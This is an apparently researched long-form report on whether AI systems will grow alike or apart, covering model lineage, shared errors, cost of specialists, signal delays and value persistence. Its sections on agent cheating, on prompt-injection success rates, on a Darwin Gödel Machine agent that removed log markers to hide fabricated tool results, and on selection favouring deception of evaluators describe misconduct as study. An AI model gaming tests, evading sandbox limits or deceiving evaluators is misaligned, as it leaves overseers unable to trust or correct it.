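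The test of the method used pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and an equal number of random pairs. The best version classified about 93% of the pairs correctly, compared with 59% for a simple rule that treats models from the same organisation as related. Prompts made of random words worked just as well. Models therefore pass on recognisable traits to the models derived from them.

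Wu and colleagues also used a method from biology to arrange the models in an evolutionary tree. The tree put them in roughly the right historical order without using release dates, and the longer branches for the Qwen and Gemma families suggested that they had changed faster than Llama. This doesn't show that the families are growing apart, because two families can change quickly in the same direction. Branch length is also a poor measure of how much training separates two models. When the team fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on ten maths problems, its DNA moved by 0.69, and with 10,000 it moved by only 0.80.

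A similarity score cannot show which of two models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, get around this by measuring how probable each model finds examples of various tasks. Fine-tuning on a task makes its examples more probable, and the model's children inherit most of this increase. For each possible parent and child, the researchers calculate:

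score = largest rise − max(second-largest rise, largest fall)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths, then fine-tunes the result on translation, and each step produces a rise of 0.5 on its own task. Compared with the maths model, the translation model shows one rise, so the score is 0.5. Compared with the base model, it shows two rises, so the score is 0. If an investigator wrongly treats the translation model as the parent of the maths model, the maths model shows only a fall, so the score is −0.5. The method chooses the tree with the highest total score.

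Ogawa and colleagues' method identified a model's parent correctly 74% of the time when they had the original training examples and 56% when they had only similar ones, compared with about 17% for guessing. They built the 25 family trees for the test, with seven or nine models in each, and assumed that no model was missing and that they knew every training task. A lineage several centuries old would probably have many gaps. Even at 74% per step, an investigator would trace ten steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time if mistakes were independent, so future historians of AI will probably need good records.

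### Whether models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right.

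| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong options per question | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 3 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | usually 9 | 13% | 42% |

The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, which is rarely true. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two unconnected models that both answer wrongly will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Part of the agreement in Kim and colleagues' study therefore probably comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by calculating how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. Models can also favour a particular position in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree,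 Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for this and still finds some sign of shared errors between GPT and Claude models, but it compares them on only 46 questions.

Tempting options cannot easily explain why some pairs agree more than others on the same test. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same company agreed 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same basic architecture 8 points more. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. Pairs agreed about 5 points more often when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only 2 points more when both models came from the same company. In both datasets, two accurate models agreed on wrong answers especially often, and *Great Models Think Alike* (2025) found the same pattern. If this pattern continues, improvement alone will make models' errors more alike, which would fit the hypothesis that better models converge on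 the same picture of the world.

Shared errors can affect people even if every company uses a different model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

### More recent models

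Newer models from different companies also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on a mixture of standard tests. (A correlation of 0 means one model's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means they match exactly.) On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen then gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All the models failed the same 17 problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about eight such problems.

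Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For five smaller open-weight models, the correlation was 0.20. The amount of independent evidence from n judges with average correlation ρ is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

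By this formula, the three leading models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Three Gemini models were about as closely correlated with one another as leading models from different companies. But a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, so models differed more by ability than by developer.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of this pattern. If 5% of the answers in a key were wrong, three perfect models would all be marked wrong on exactly those questions, and their errors would be perfectly correlated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the result for the open-weight models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels would make little difference. The higher correlation among the best models is therefore less certain than the finding that models in general share errors.

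Forecasting avoids the problem of tempting options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Models can share many errors and still differ in which questions they get right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested got the right answer.

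### The sameness of models' writing

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models often write much the same thing even when a request, such as one for a poem or a slogan, has no correct answer. On a scale where 1 means an identical meaning, answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71–0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, collected 50 answers from each, and reported two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

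In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these results overstate the sameness. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, which raises their similarity scores. When the team paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

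But their own results still show a lot of repetition. Across 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Most of the variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Different instructions made the answers more varied, so some of the sameness comes from how models write by default rather than from limits on what they can write.

People might also choose the river metaphor, but Jiang and colleagues did not ask any people. A separate study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people and found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's answers were.

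### How often AI agents cheat

Models that share many errors can still behave very differently when they have a chance to cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could exploit a loophole instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

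OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, iAfrica reports, but the ranking changes with the kind of misconduct. Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such differences would be lost in a single score for how well a model behaves.

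The Center for AI Safety also found a wide range using a test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. In both tests, Grok cheated far more often than Claude. But Opus 5.5's rate on CheatBench is more than twice its rate in Gray Swan's test, so the exact numbers depend heavily on the scenarios.

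Models also cheat in different ways. In cybersecurity tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cheating means taking a prohibited action or going beyond the limits of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or looked for answers online, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their closed test environment. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and treats its figures as minimum estimates because that model may miss some cases.

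Training probably explains much of the variation. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that models often pick up cheating in training, where they can earn a reward by passing a test without doing the work. AISI likewise concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, not only on ability. This suggests developers could narrow the gaps quickly. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, hopes publishing the results will start a "race to the top". If it does, customers' choices would make models more alike. If customers cared more about price or speed, the differences could persist or grow.

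### Comparing values across developers

Some studies find that each developer's models have a recognisable character. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave models dilemmas in which two good aims conflict, then sorted the values in their answers into 26 categories. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. For other values, models varied widely, but not by developer.

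Other studies find more agreement. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) collected 366,120 choices between competing values from eight models. All eight ranked security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) among their top three of ten values, and all ranked either power or pleasure last. Four ranked universalism first, and the other four security. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most unusual, with self-direction in second place.

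*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on everyday dilemmas from online advice forums. All three favoured personal growth over security and put kindness and connection to others last. In the study of eight models, kindness came third for seven. The two studies define these values differently, but their conflicting results still raise the possibility that models give similar answers because a test steers them all the same way, and that another test might steer them in a different direction.

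Models from different companies can also be similar. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how far models favour the individual over the group when they advise people from different cultures. Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation, while Gemini's bias towards the individual was about a third of a standard deviation lower. All these studies record what models say or choose in a test, and a model that ranks security highly there might still take risks when it controls real money or machines.

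### From a few years to centuries

Most of these measurements cover a single point in time. Kim and colleagues compared strong models with weak ones rather than following lineages as they improved. Tests also become less useful for comparing errors as models improve, because a model that gets 99% of 10,000 questions right leaves only 100 errors to compare. No single test has yet been repeated over a long enough period to show whether AI systems as a whole are growing apart.

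The evidence is good enough to show that AI systems from separate companies can make correlated errors, and that systems with similar errors can still behave differently. Neither finding depends on what happens over centuries, which is much harder to predict because a trend too slow to notice now could eventually matter most.

A few years of data could hardly show whether two lineages of AI systems will grow apart until they share almost nothing or settle at a stable level of overlap. Suppose that they currently share 90% of their learned material, and that each generation replaces 2% of this shared material with private material. They would still share 85% after three generations, but only 0.2% after 300. If they also copied from each other, so that 2% of the private material became shared in each generation, they would again share 85% after three generations, but in the long run the figure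 would settle at 50%.

The causes of today's similarity may not last. Most language models have learned from much the same human writing, and their developers compete for many of the same customers. A factory controller that spent a century learning from its own machines would have less in common with a medical assistant that learned from patients. But developers can already train a new model on a rival's answers, which could keep different developers' models similar. Public tests don't cover military systems or models that companies keep to themselves, and these may differ more from one another than the products on sale.

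Researchers could start a longer record now by putting the same prompts to new models every year and keeping the old models for comparison. Wu and colleagues' method would suit this, because adding a new model does not change the results for earlier ones. The prompts would need to cover conduct as well as knowledge, since exam answers alone would not have shown the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

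## How wide the range of abilities could become

Wang and colleagues' heating controller has 1.5 billion weights. Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The range of abilities could become much wider over the centuries, or very capable general systems could take over the work of all the others. Which happens depends largely on what each kind of system costs to run and, for the largest systems, also on the speed of light.

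### The present spread of ability and cost

Ergo is an open-weight model designed mainly for writing software and for multi-step tasks. Expansión's *Amazon desafía a las IA chinas con un modelo abierto* (2026) reports results for Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 on one of Amazon's own programming tests. Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% of the tasks and Ergo solved 65.4%. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Opus 5.5 took about 3.5 times as long and cost about ten times as much.

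The better choice depends on how much damage a failure does. If a failed task costs the customer F dollars, the expected cost of each task is:

Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346 × F

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147 × F

These are equal when F is about $64, so Ergo is cheaper for work where mistakes cost less than that, and Opus 5.5 for work where they cost more. A customer who can easily recognise failures could also try Ergo first and pass only its failures to Opus 5.5. This would cost about $6.30 per task if the failures took Opus 5.5 no longer than usual, and it should solve at least as many tasks as Opus 5.5 alone. ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on general AI, told the audience at Ergo's launch that the frontier of AI combines intelligence with speed and cost. Although he was promoting the cheaper model, these calculations support his claim.

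Abilities also vary widely within one system. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

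Gaps like these could leave room for specialists, but at OpenAI people currently fill them, and the gaps may not last. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions OpenAI's warning that researchers may have given the agents different work as the agents improved, which could account for some of the rise.

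### What could keep specialists in use

Specialists are often much cheaper to run. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. According to the same estimate, small models could handle 40–70% of the requests that three open agent systems send to large ones. Many of these requests involve repetitive work, such as calling a tool in a fixed format. In one test of choosing software tools, a specially trained model with 8 billion weights beat a general one with 402 billion.

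However, each specialist needs its own training, while a general model spreads the cost of training over many uses. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) examines this trade-off for vision models trained for the particular places where they will work. A small specialist could outperform a general model that needed four times as much computation. The number of uses after which a specialist becomes cheaper is:

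N = T / (g − s)

Here T is the extra cost of training the specialist, and g and s are the costs of using the general model and the specialist once. Suppose training costs $30,000, the general model costs 1 cent per decision, and the specialist costs a quarter of a cent. The specialist pays for itself after 4 million decisions, or about 15 months for a factory controller that makes one decision every ten seconds. If the general model's price halved and the specialist's stayed the same, this would take almost four years. A general model could therefore displace specialists by becoming cheaper, without becoming better at their work.

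General models can also make specialist models cheaper to train. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) used large models to write training examples for a small one that answers questions about shipping. This cut the annual cost from an estimated $2.19 million to $8,400. The small model was right only 75% of the time, which would be too low for many jobs.

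Some devices cannot run a general model at any price. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for each token, but the computer running it has to store all 1.1 trillion. At one byte per weight, that takes 1.1 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for the heating controller. A sensor that has to run for years on a battery might not have enough energy to run even the controller.

Certification may favour specialised systems for longer than price does. A thermostat that can read 200 temperatures and has 50 settings has 10,000 possible inputs, and an inspector can test them all. Nobody can test every message that a person might send to a general model. An inspector who relies on random tests instead needs about three million without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses. A new version would need testing again. The makers of a pacemaker or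 an aircraft part might therefore prefer a small system that stays the same for twenty years to a general one that changes every year. A general AI could help them by writing a small control program and a proof that the program meets its safety rules.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes choosing the model with the highest value of:

performance in its field / (energy + λ × cost)

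The number λ sets how much money matters compared with energy. If only cost counts, Ergo scores about 46 percentage points per dollar on Amazon's test, and Opus 5.5 scores about 6. But a model that was right 10% of the time and cost one cent would score 1,000. The formula makes sense only with a minimum standard of performance, which the paper calls "task-relevant sufficiency." A hospital and a computer game developer would set that minimum very differently, so they might choose different models even if they used the same formula.

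### Whether one general model could replace every specialist

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should specialise, so that the same system would not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Like Millidge, Goldfeder and colleagues think specialists make better use of limited resources. Training a model on several tasks can also make it worse at each of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. The paper's main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which made great progress in predicting protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that purpose.

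Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is weaker support than it sounds, because most possible problems are meaningless patterns that nobody needs to learn. Real tasks have a lot in common, so a model that learns to read and do arithmetic can use both skills in medicine, law and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on related tasks can help.

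Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended the idea of general intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. AI systems also have limited time and memory, but a general system does not need to master every possible problem to replace all the specialists people use.

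A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the case for a single general model. If a model makes no avoidable errors on a mixture of tasks, it matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. This is easiest to see when each input shows which task it belongs to, because the avoidable error on the mixture is then the average of the avoidable errors on the tasks. None of these can be negative, so if their average is zero, they are all zero. A specialist, by contrast, may ignore distinctions that matter for other tasks. For example, a machine that sorts mushrooms by weight can ignore whether they are poisonous, which a cook needs to know.

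The theorem concerns a perfect model and leaves out the cost of running it. A very good but imperfect model could still have a serious weakness. If its avoidable error rate averaged 0.1% over 100 equally common tasks, all of that error might come from one task, where the rate would be 10% and a specialist could do much better.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generalist would take over a market of AI agents. The agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and kept any reward for the result. Agents that ran out of money dropped out, and altered copies of the richest ones joined the market. For questions about company finances, most agents could use only one of four tools, such as a search engine for official filings. One generalist could use all four, but the specialists still won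 many auctions. The generalist's instructions had become a long list of general precautions, while the filings specialist had learned to check the exact company, document and period.

The auction rules may have helped the specialists. Each newcomer bid slightly more than the highest rival bid and never changed its bid, so it could outbid the generalist without being better, at least until it went bankrupt. All the agents also ran on the same language model and differed only in their instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that narrow instructions can be useful, but it is also consistent with one general model being able to play every specialist.

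Comparative advantage protects AI specialists less than it protects human ones. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because every hour spent typing is an hour not spent operating. But a computer that runs a specialist model can often run a general model instead. The specialist therefore has to do more work for each dollar of computing, or run where the general model cannot. It might also survive in a niche too small to be worth serving with a larger system.

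General models could also create specialist models as needed and delete them afterwards. The world might then contain millions of narrow systems with very different abilities, all descended from a few general ones.

### How the speed of light limits large systems

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 299,792 kilometres per second in empty space. Dividing the distance by this speed gives the shortest possible time for a signal to arrive:

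| Distance | One-way signal time | Most questions and answers, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Across a 3 cm computer chip | 0.1 billionths of a second | 5 billion per second |
| Across a 300 m data centre | 1 millionth of a second | 500,000 per second |
| Through the Earth, 12,742 km | 0.04 seconds | 12 per second |
| Across a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, 299 million km | 17 minutes | 43 per day |
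| To Alpha Centauri, 4.37 light years | 4.4 years | 34 in 300 years |

Real delays are longer because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, and cables follow the Earth's surface instead of going straight through it. A signal to the other side of the planet therefore takes about 0.1 seconds.

Millidge notes that minds would become broader but slower as they grew. A sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume, so it can hold eight times as much memory of the same kind. Heat escapes through the surface, which is only four times as large, so if heat is the limit, the sphere can do about four times as much computing. Signals take twice as long to cross it.

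Each part of a large system could still think as quickly as a small system. The delay matters only when the parts have to act as a unit. Suppose that two branches of a ticket office on opposite sides of the Earth each have a customer for the last seat. If both sell it immediately, they will have sold the same seat twice. To avoid this, one branch has to check with the other, or both have to check with a central office. Getting an answer from the centre takes at least 0.04 seconds in a system the size of the Earth, but 17 minutes in one as wide as the Earth's orbit.

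Distant parts therefore need to make urgent decisions themselves. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour would move 2.4 metres while waiting for an answer from the far side of the Earth, even if the signal could go straight through the planet. An AI system at Alpha Centauri that asked Earth for advice would wait 8.7 years. If it produced one generation of successors each year, the answer would reach the eighth or ninth generation and would be based on a report sent before any of the successors existed.

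Physics does not require distant systems to become different, however. The home system could send regular updates, and a distant system that installed them all would stay a few years out of date without diverging further. Copies that followed the same rules and faced the same circumstances could also make matching decisions without consulting each other. Millidge expects a large AI system to send autonomous successors to other stars. How far its influence could spread would then depend on how well it could align them with its aims.

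Large AI systems could also contain much narrower specialists than exist today. Millidge compares these systems to bodies. A bacterium has to find food, defend itself and reproduce, while a liver cell can leave most of this to the rest of the body. Similarly, part of a planet-wide AI might only check one kind of proof.

### The space of possible minds

A single scale from weak to strong would not capture all these differences. In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued that the space of possible systems has many divisions, rather than a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't, or a smooth continuum. Greater accuracy, for example, will never turn a thermostat into a program that makes plans. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and explain which mechanisms make this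 possible. He also pointed out that identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs.

Murray Shanahan's "Conscious Exotica" (2016) takes up Sloman's proposal and arranges minds by how human-like they are and how much capacity for consciousness they have. In "The Universe of Minds" (2014), Roman Yampolskiy treats minds as software and concludes that infinitely many are possible. Most possible programs do nothing useful, though, so his conclusion is a poor guide to how many kinds of mind people or AI systems would ever build.

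*The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) objects to measuring AI on a human scale. It defines a generally intelligent system as one that responds successfully, and fairly evenly, to whatever it meets in the environment it can sense. This makes it hard to rank a system that almost always succeeds in a simple environment against one that succeeds less often in a complex one. Dolgikh also suggests that AI systems may form their own aims and, because they develop faster than people, move steadily further from human intelligence. The argument is conceptual, and current language models are a partial counterexample because they learn so much from human writing.

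AI systems that learn in unfamiliar environments might think less like people. Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* distinguishes "Close AIs," which think more or less as people do, from "Far AIs," which think in ways people cannot understand. It proposes letting some AI systems teach themselves on the Moon or in deep ocean trenches, where they would face fine dust or enormous pressure. If they still developed the same mathematical concepts as people, that would count against the view that people invented mathematics for their own purposes, and support the idea that capable systems converge on the same picture of the world, even if their abilities remain very different.

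### Five kinds of system that might coexist

The following kinds are plausible, but the list is only a sketch:

| Kind | What it would do well | What it would do badly | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny controller in a valve or pacemaker | React quickly, run on little power and pass exhaustive tests | Cope with anything outside its job | Such controllers exist |
| Specialist model on a local computer | Do routine expert work cheaply and keep data private | Notice problems outside its field | Such models exist, but cheaper general ones could replace them |
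| General model in a data centre | Solve unfamiliar problems and train specialists | Do simple work cheaply or pass a complete test | Such models exist, but nobody knows how capable they could become |
| Planet-scale system with many parts | Combine information from everywhere and run huge projects | Make a joint decision in under 0.04 seconds | The delay is physics, but the design is a guess |
| System spread around a star | Store vast amounts of information and do very long calculations | Make a joint decision in under 17 minutes if it is as wide as the Earth's orbit | The delay is physics, but whether anyone would build it is a guess |

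If computers improved enough for a general model to fit in a valve and run on almost no power, the three smallest kinds might merge into one. A hospital might still keep a simple controller because its inspectors could test it completely. Better computers would not shorten the minimum delays in the two largest kinds.

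## Whether AI systems could keep their values over centuries

A valve controller and a planet-wide AI could have very different abilities and still aim at the same things, if each lineage kept its values as it changed. But a small risk of losing a value at each redesign becomes a large risk over hundreds of redesigns.

Suppose that developers, whether people or AI systems, redesign a system twice a year, and that each successor keeps a particular value, such as honesty, with a probability of 99%. The chance that the value survives 200 years without a break is:

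0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

This is about 2%, and the value is more likely than not to be lost within 35 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 3,800 per redesign. Even then, a lineage with ten such values would have only a 35% chance of keeping them all for 200 years, if each were lost independently of the others.

Nobody has measured how often a real lineage of AI systems fails to keep its values, and developers do not always want values to last. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, OpenAI writes its guidelines for how models should behave to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought still thinks that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, the failure rate could be low even if nobody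 tried to preserve values, and early mistakes would persist along with early successes.

### Exact copies and repairs

The 2% figure is based on the assumptions that every redesign carries the same independent risk and that nobody ever restores a lost value. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer greatly. Suppose half of all lineages had developers careful enough never to lose the value, and the other half had a 2% chance of losing it at each redesign. The average risk per redesign would still be 1%, but the value would survive in about 50% of lineages.

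Exact copies avoid the risk. If nine out of ten replacements only moved the same weights to new hardware, there would be 40 redesigns in 200 years, and the value would have a 67% chance of surviving them. Inspection helps more. If every replacement were a redesign but inspectors caught and corrected 95% of failures before release, the chance would be 82%.

Developers could also restore a lost value. If each later redesign had a 20% chance of restoring it, the lineage would have the value about 95% of the time in the long run, although the chance of never losing it would still be 2%. Even a single lapse could be unacceptable in a system that controls weapons, while an occasional lapse might be tolerable in one that recommends films.

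Repairing an AI system's values requires a fixed standard to compare them against. If AI systems from the same lineage did the checking, they might lose the same value and approve a successor without it. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes an archive of original minds, which could provide such a standard.

### What selection adds

The arithmetic so far covers a single lineage. In a population, systems that keep a value may also have more or fewer successors than systems that lose it. The first term of the Price equation measures this selection. The second measures change between systems and their successors, which includes the 1% risk of losing a value.

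If honest systems got 5% more successors than dishonest ones and 1% of the honest systems' successors lost the value, the share of honest systems would settle at about 79%, even if no dishonest lineage ever became honest again. With an advantage below about 1%, honesty would eventually disappear. Competition can therefore preserve a value that few individual lineages would keep for long, but only if systems with that value get enough extra successors. Millidge expects cooperative values to provide an advantage. A value that left systems with fewer successors would disappear faster than one would calculate from a single lineage.

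The equation can also track fitness itself, the number of successors a system gets. If all successors are exact copies, the second term is zero, and average fitness rises by its variance divided by its mean. For example, if half of a population gets one successor each and half gets three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved a version of this result in 1930. The result fails if copying often goes wrong. Harris describes how a less fit type can beat a fitter one if small changes harm it less, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

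### Harris's tree of programs

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, therefore replaces mutation with an infinite tree of programs. The tree starts from one program and branches to each successor that program might design, with a probability for each branch. Every successor branches in the same way, and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. People set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get, but they do not control what it designs.

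A program's success in this model depends on all its descendants. Harris measures it with the lineage exponent:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s)

Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, and the limit is the value the expression approaches as s grows. The exponent is thus the lineage's average growth factor per generation. Because growth multiplies, fluctuations in fitness lower this average. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 3 and 1 has an exponent of √3, or about 1.73, even though its ordinary average fitness is 2. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1.8 will overtake it and be more than twice as large after 20 generations.

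Fitness does not necessarily rise. In the simplest tree, each program has only one possible successor, so there are no alternatives for selection to act on. If every successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall towards zero.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest value any program can reach if two conditions hold. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself.

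Suppose that every program has a fitness of 2 and that η, the share of an unlocked program's successors that are locked, is 5%. Locked copies then double in each generation, while unlocked programs multiply by only 1.9. After 100 generations, unlocked programs make up 0.6% of the population. If a better program appears, its locked copies will eventually outnumber the older ones.

Copies with locked values would keep them perfectly, but fitness would decide which copies spread. A population could end up with very stable values that nobody wanted. If fitness had no upper limit, even locking would not guarantee a good result, since a new design could keep overtaking all older locked copies, and most of its successors could be failures.

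The model is much simpler than real AI development. Its programs cannot communicate, merge their code or respond to what people do. Merging could restore a value that one lineage had lost but another had kept, which is impossible in the model because the branches of its tree never rejoin.

### When selection favours deception

In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success at deceiving evaluators. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, the most capable honest programs have a fitness of 10 and lose to equally capable deceivers with a fitness of 13. Harris proves that under η-locking, with limited fitness and two traits that evolve independently, both ability and deception will approach their maximum.

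If deception gained a program 3 points when it worked and lost it 12 when evaluators caught it, the program would benefit on average only if they caught it less than 20% of the time. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective, automated tests. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving people, but they could still cheat the tests.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* cites an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. A test checked for markers in an agent's logs to detect when the agent had made up tool results. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. The automated test had rewarded hiding the problem, without any human judge being involved.

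### How a value can disappear by accident

A value can also disappear when selection acts on a different trait. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues studied, accuracy collapsed where agents had to pay for each token, although no rule punished accuracy. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection for short answers also favored wrong ones. Caution could disappear in the same way, because an agent that checks with a customer before acting uses more tokens than one that guesses.

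The experiment also gives a rough idea of the second term in the Price equation. In a control group, the researchers removed two randomly chosen agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. No prompt had an advantage, but average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and average token use rose from 310 to 383.

With only ten runs, chance could explain both changes. They could also have occurred because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate, although it was told only to vary them. An AI system that designed successors might have similar tendencies, which would push all the lineages it worked on in the same direction, so their losses of a value would not be independent.

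The weights of the agents' model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, never changed, so the experiment is evidence about how instructions change under competition, and only indirectly about values trained into a model's weights.

### How long a learned rule lasts

Later training can also undo a value. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled AI agents that have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one choice, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce.

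If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, a single agent does best by always choosing the task. But a lineage in which every copy does this will die out in the first generation that rewards the rule, so it has only about a 1% chance of lasting 20 generations. A mix of copies protects the lineage from total loss, much as a varied portfolio protects an investor. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. If each successful copy has two successors, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation in the long run.

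Agents in the model can learn how often the environment rewards each choice. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people provide the rewards. Suppose that an agent has met a situation H times with people, who always rewarded following the rule. It then meets the same situation n times in training that rewards only the task. If it started with no preference, its chance of breaking the rule is:

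(1 + n) / (2 + H + n)

After 100 lessons from people, this chance is about 1%. It takes 100 rounds of the new training to raise it to 50%. The first violation usually comes much sooner, even if an evaluator checks only one copy per round:

| Memory | Lessons from people | Rounds until at least half of copies break the rule | Rounds until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every lesson equally | 10 | 10 | 4 |
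| Counts every lesson equally | 100 | 100 | 12 |
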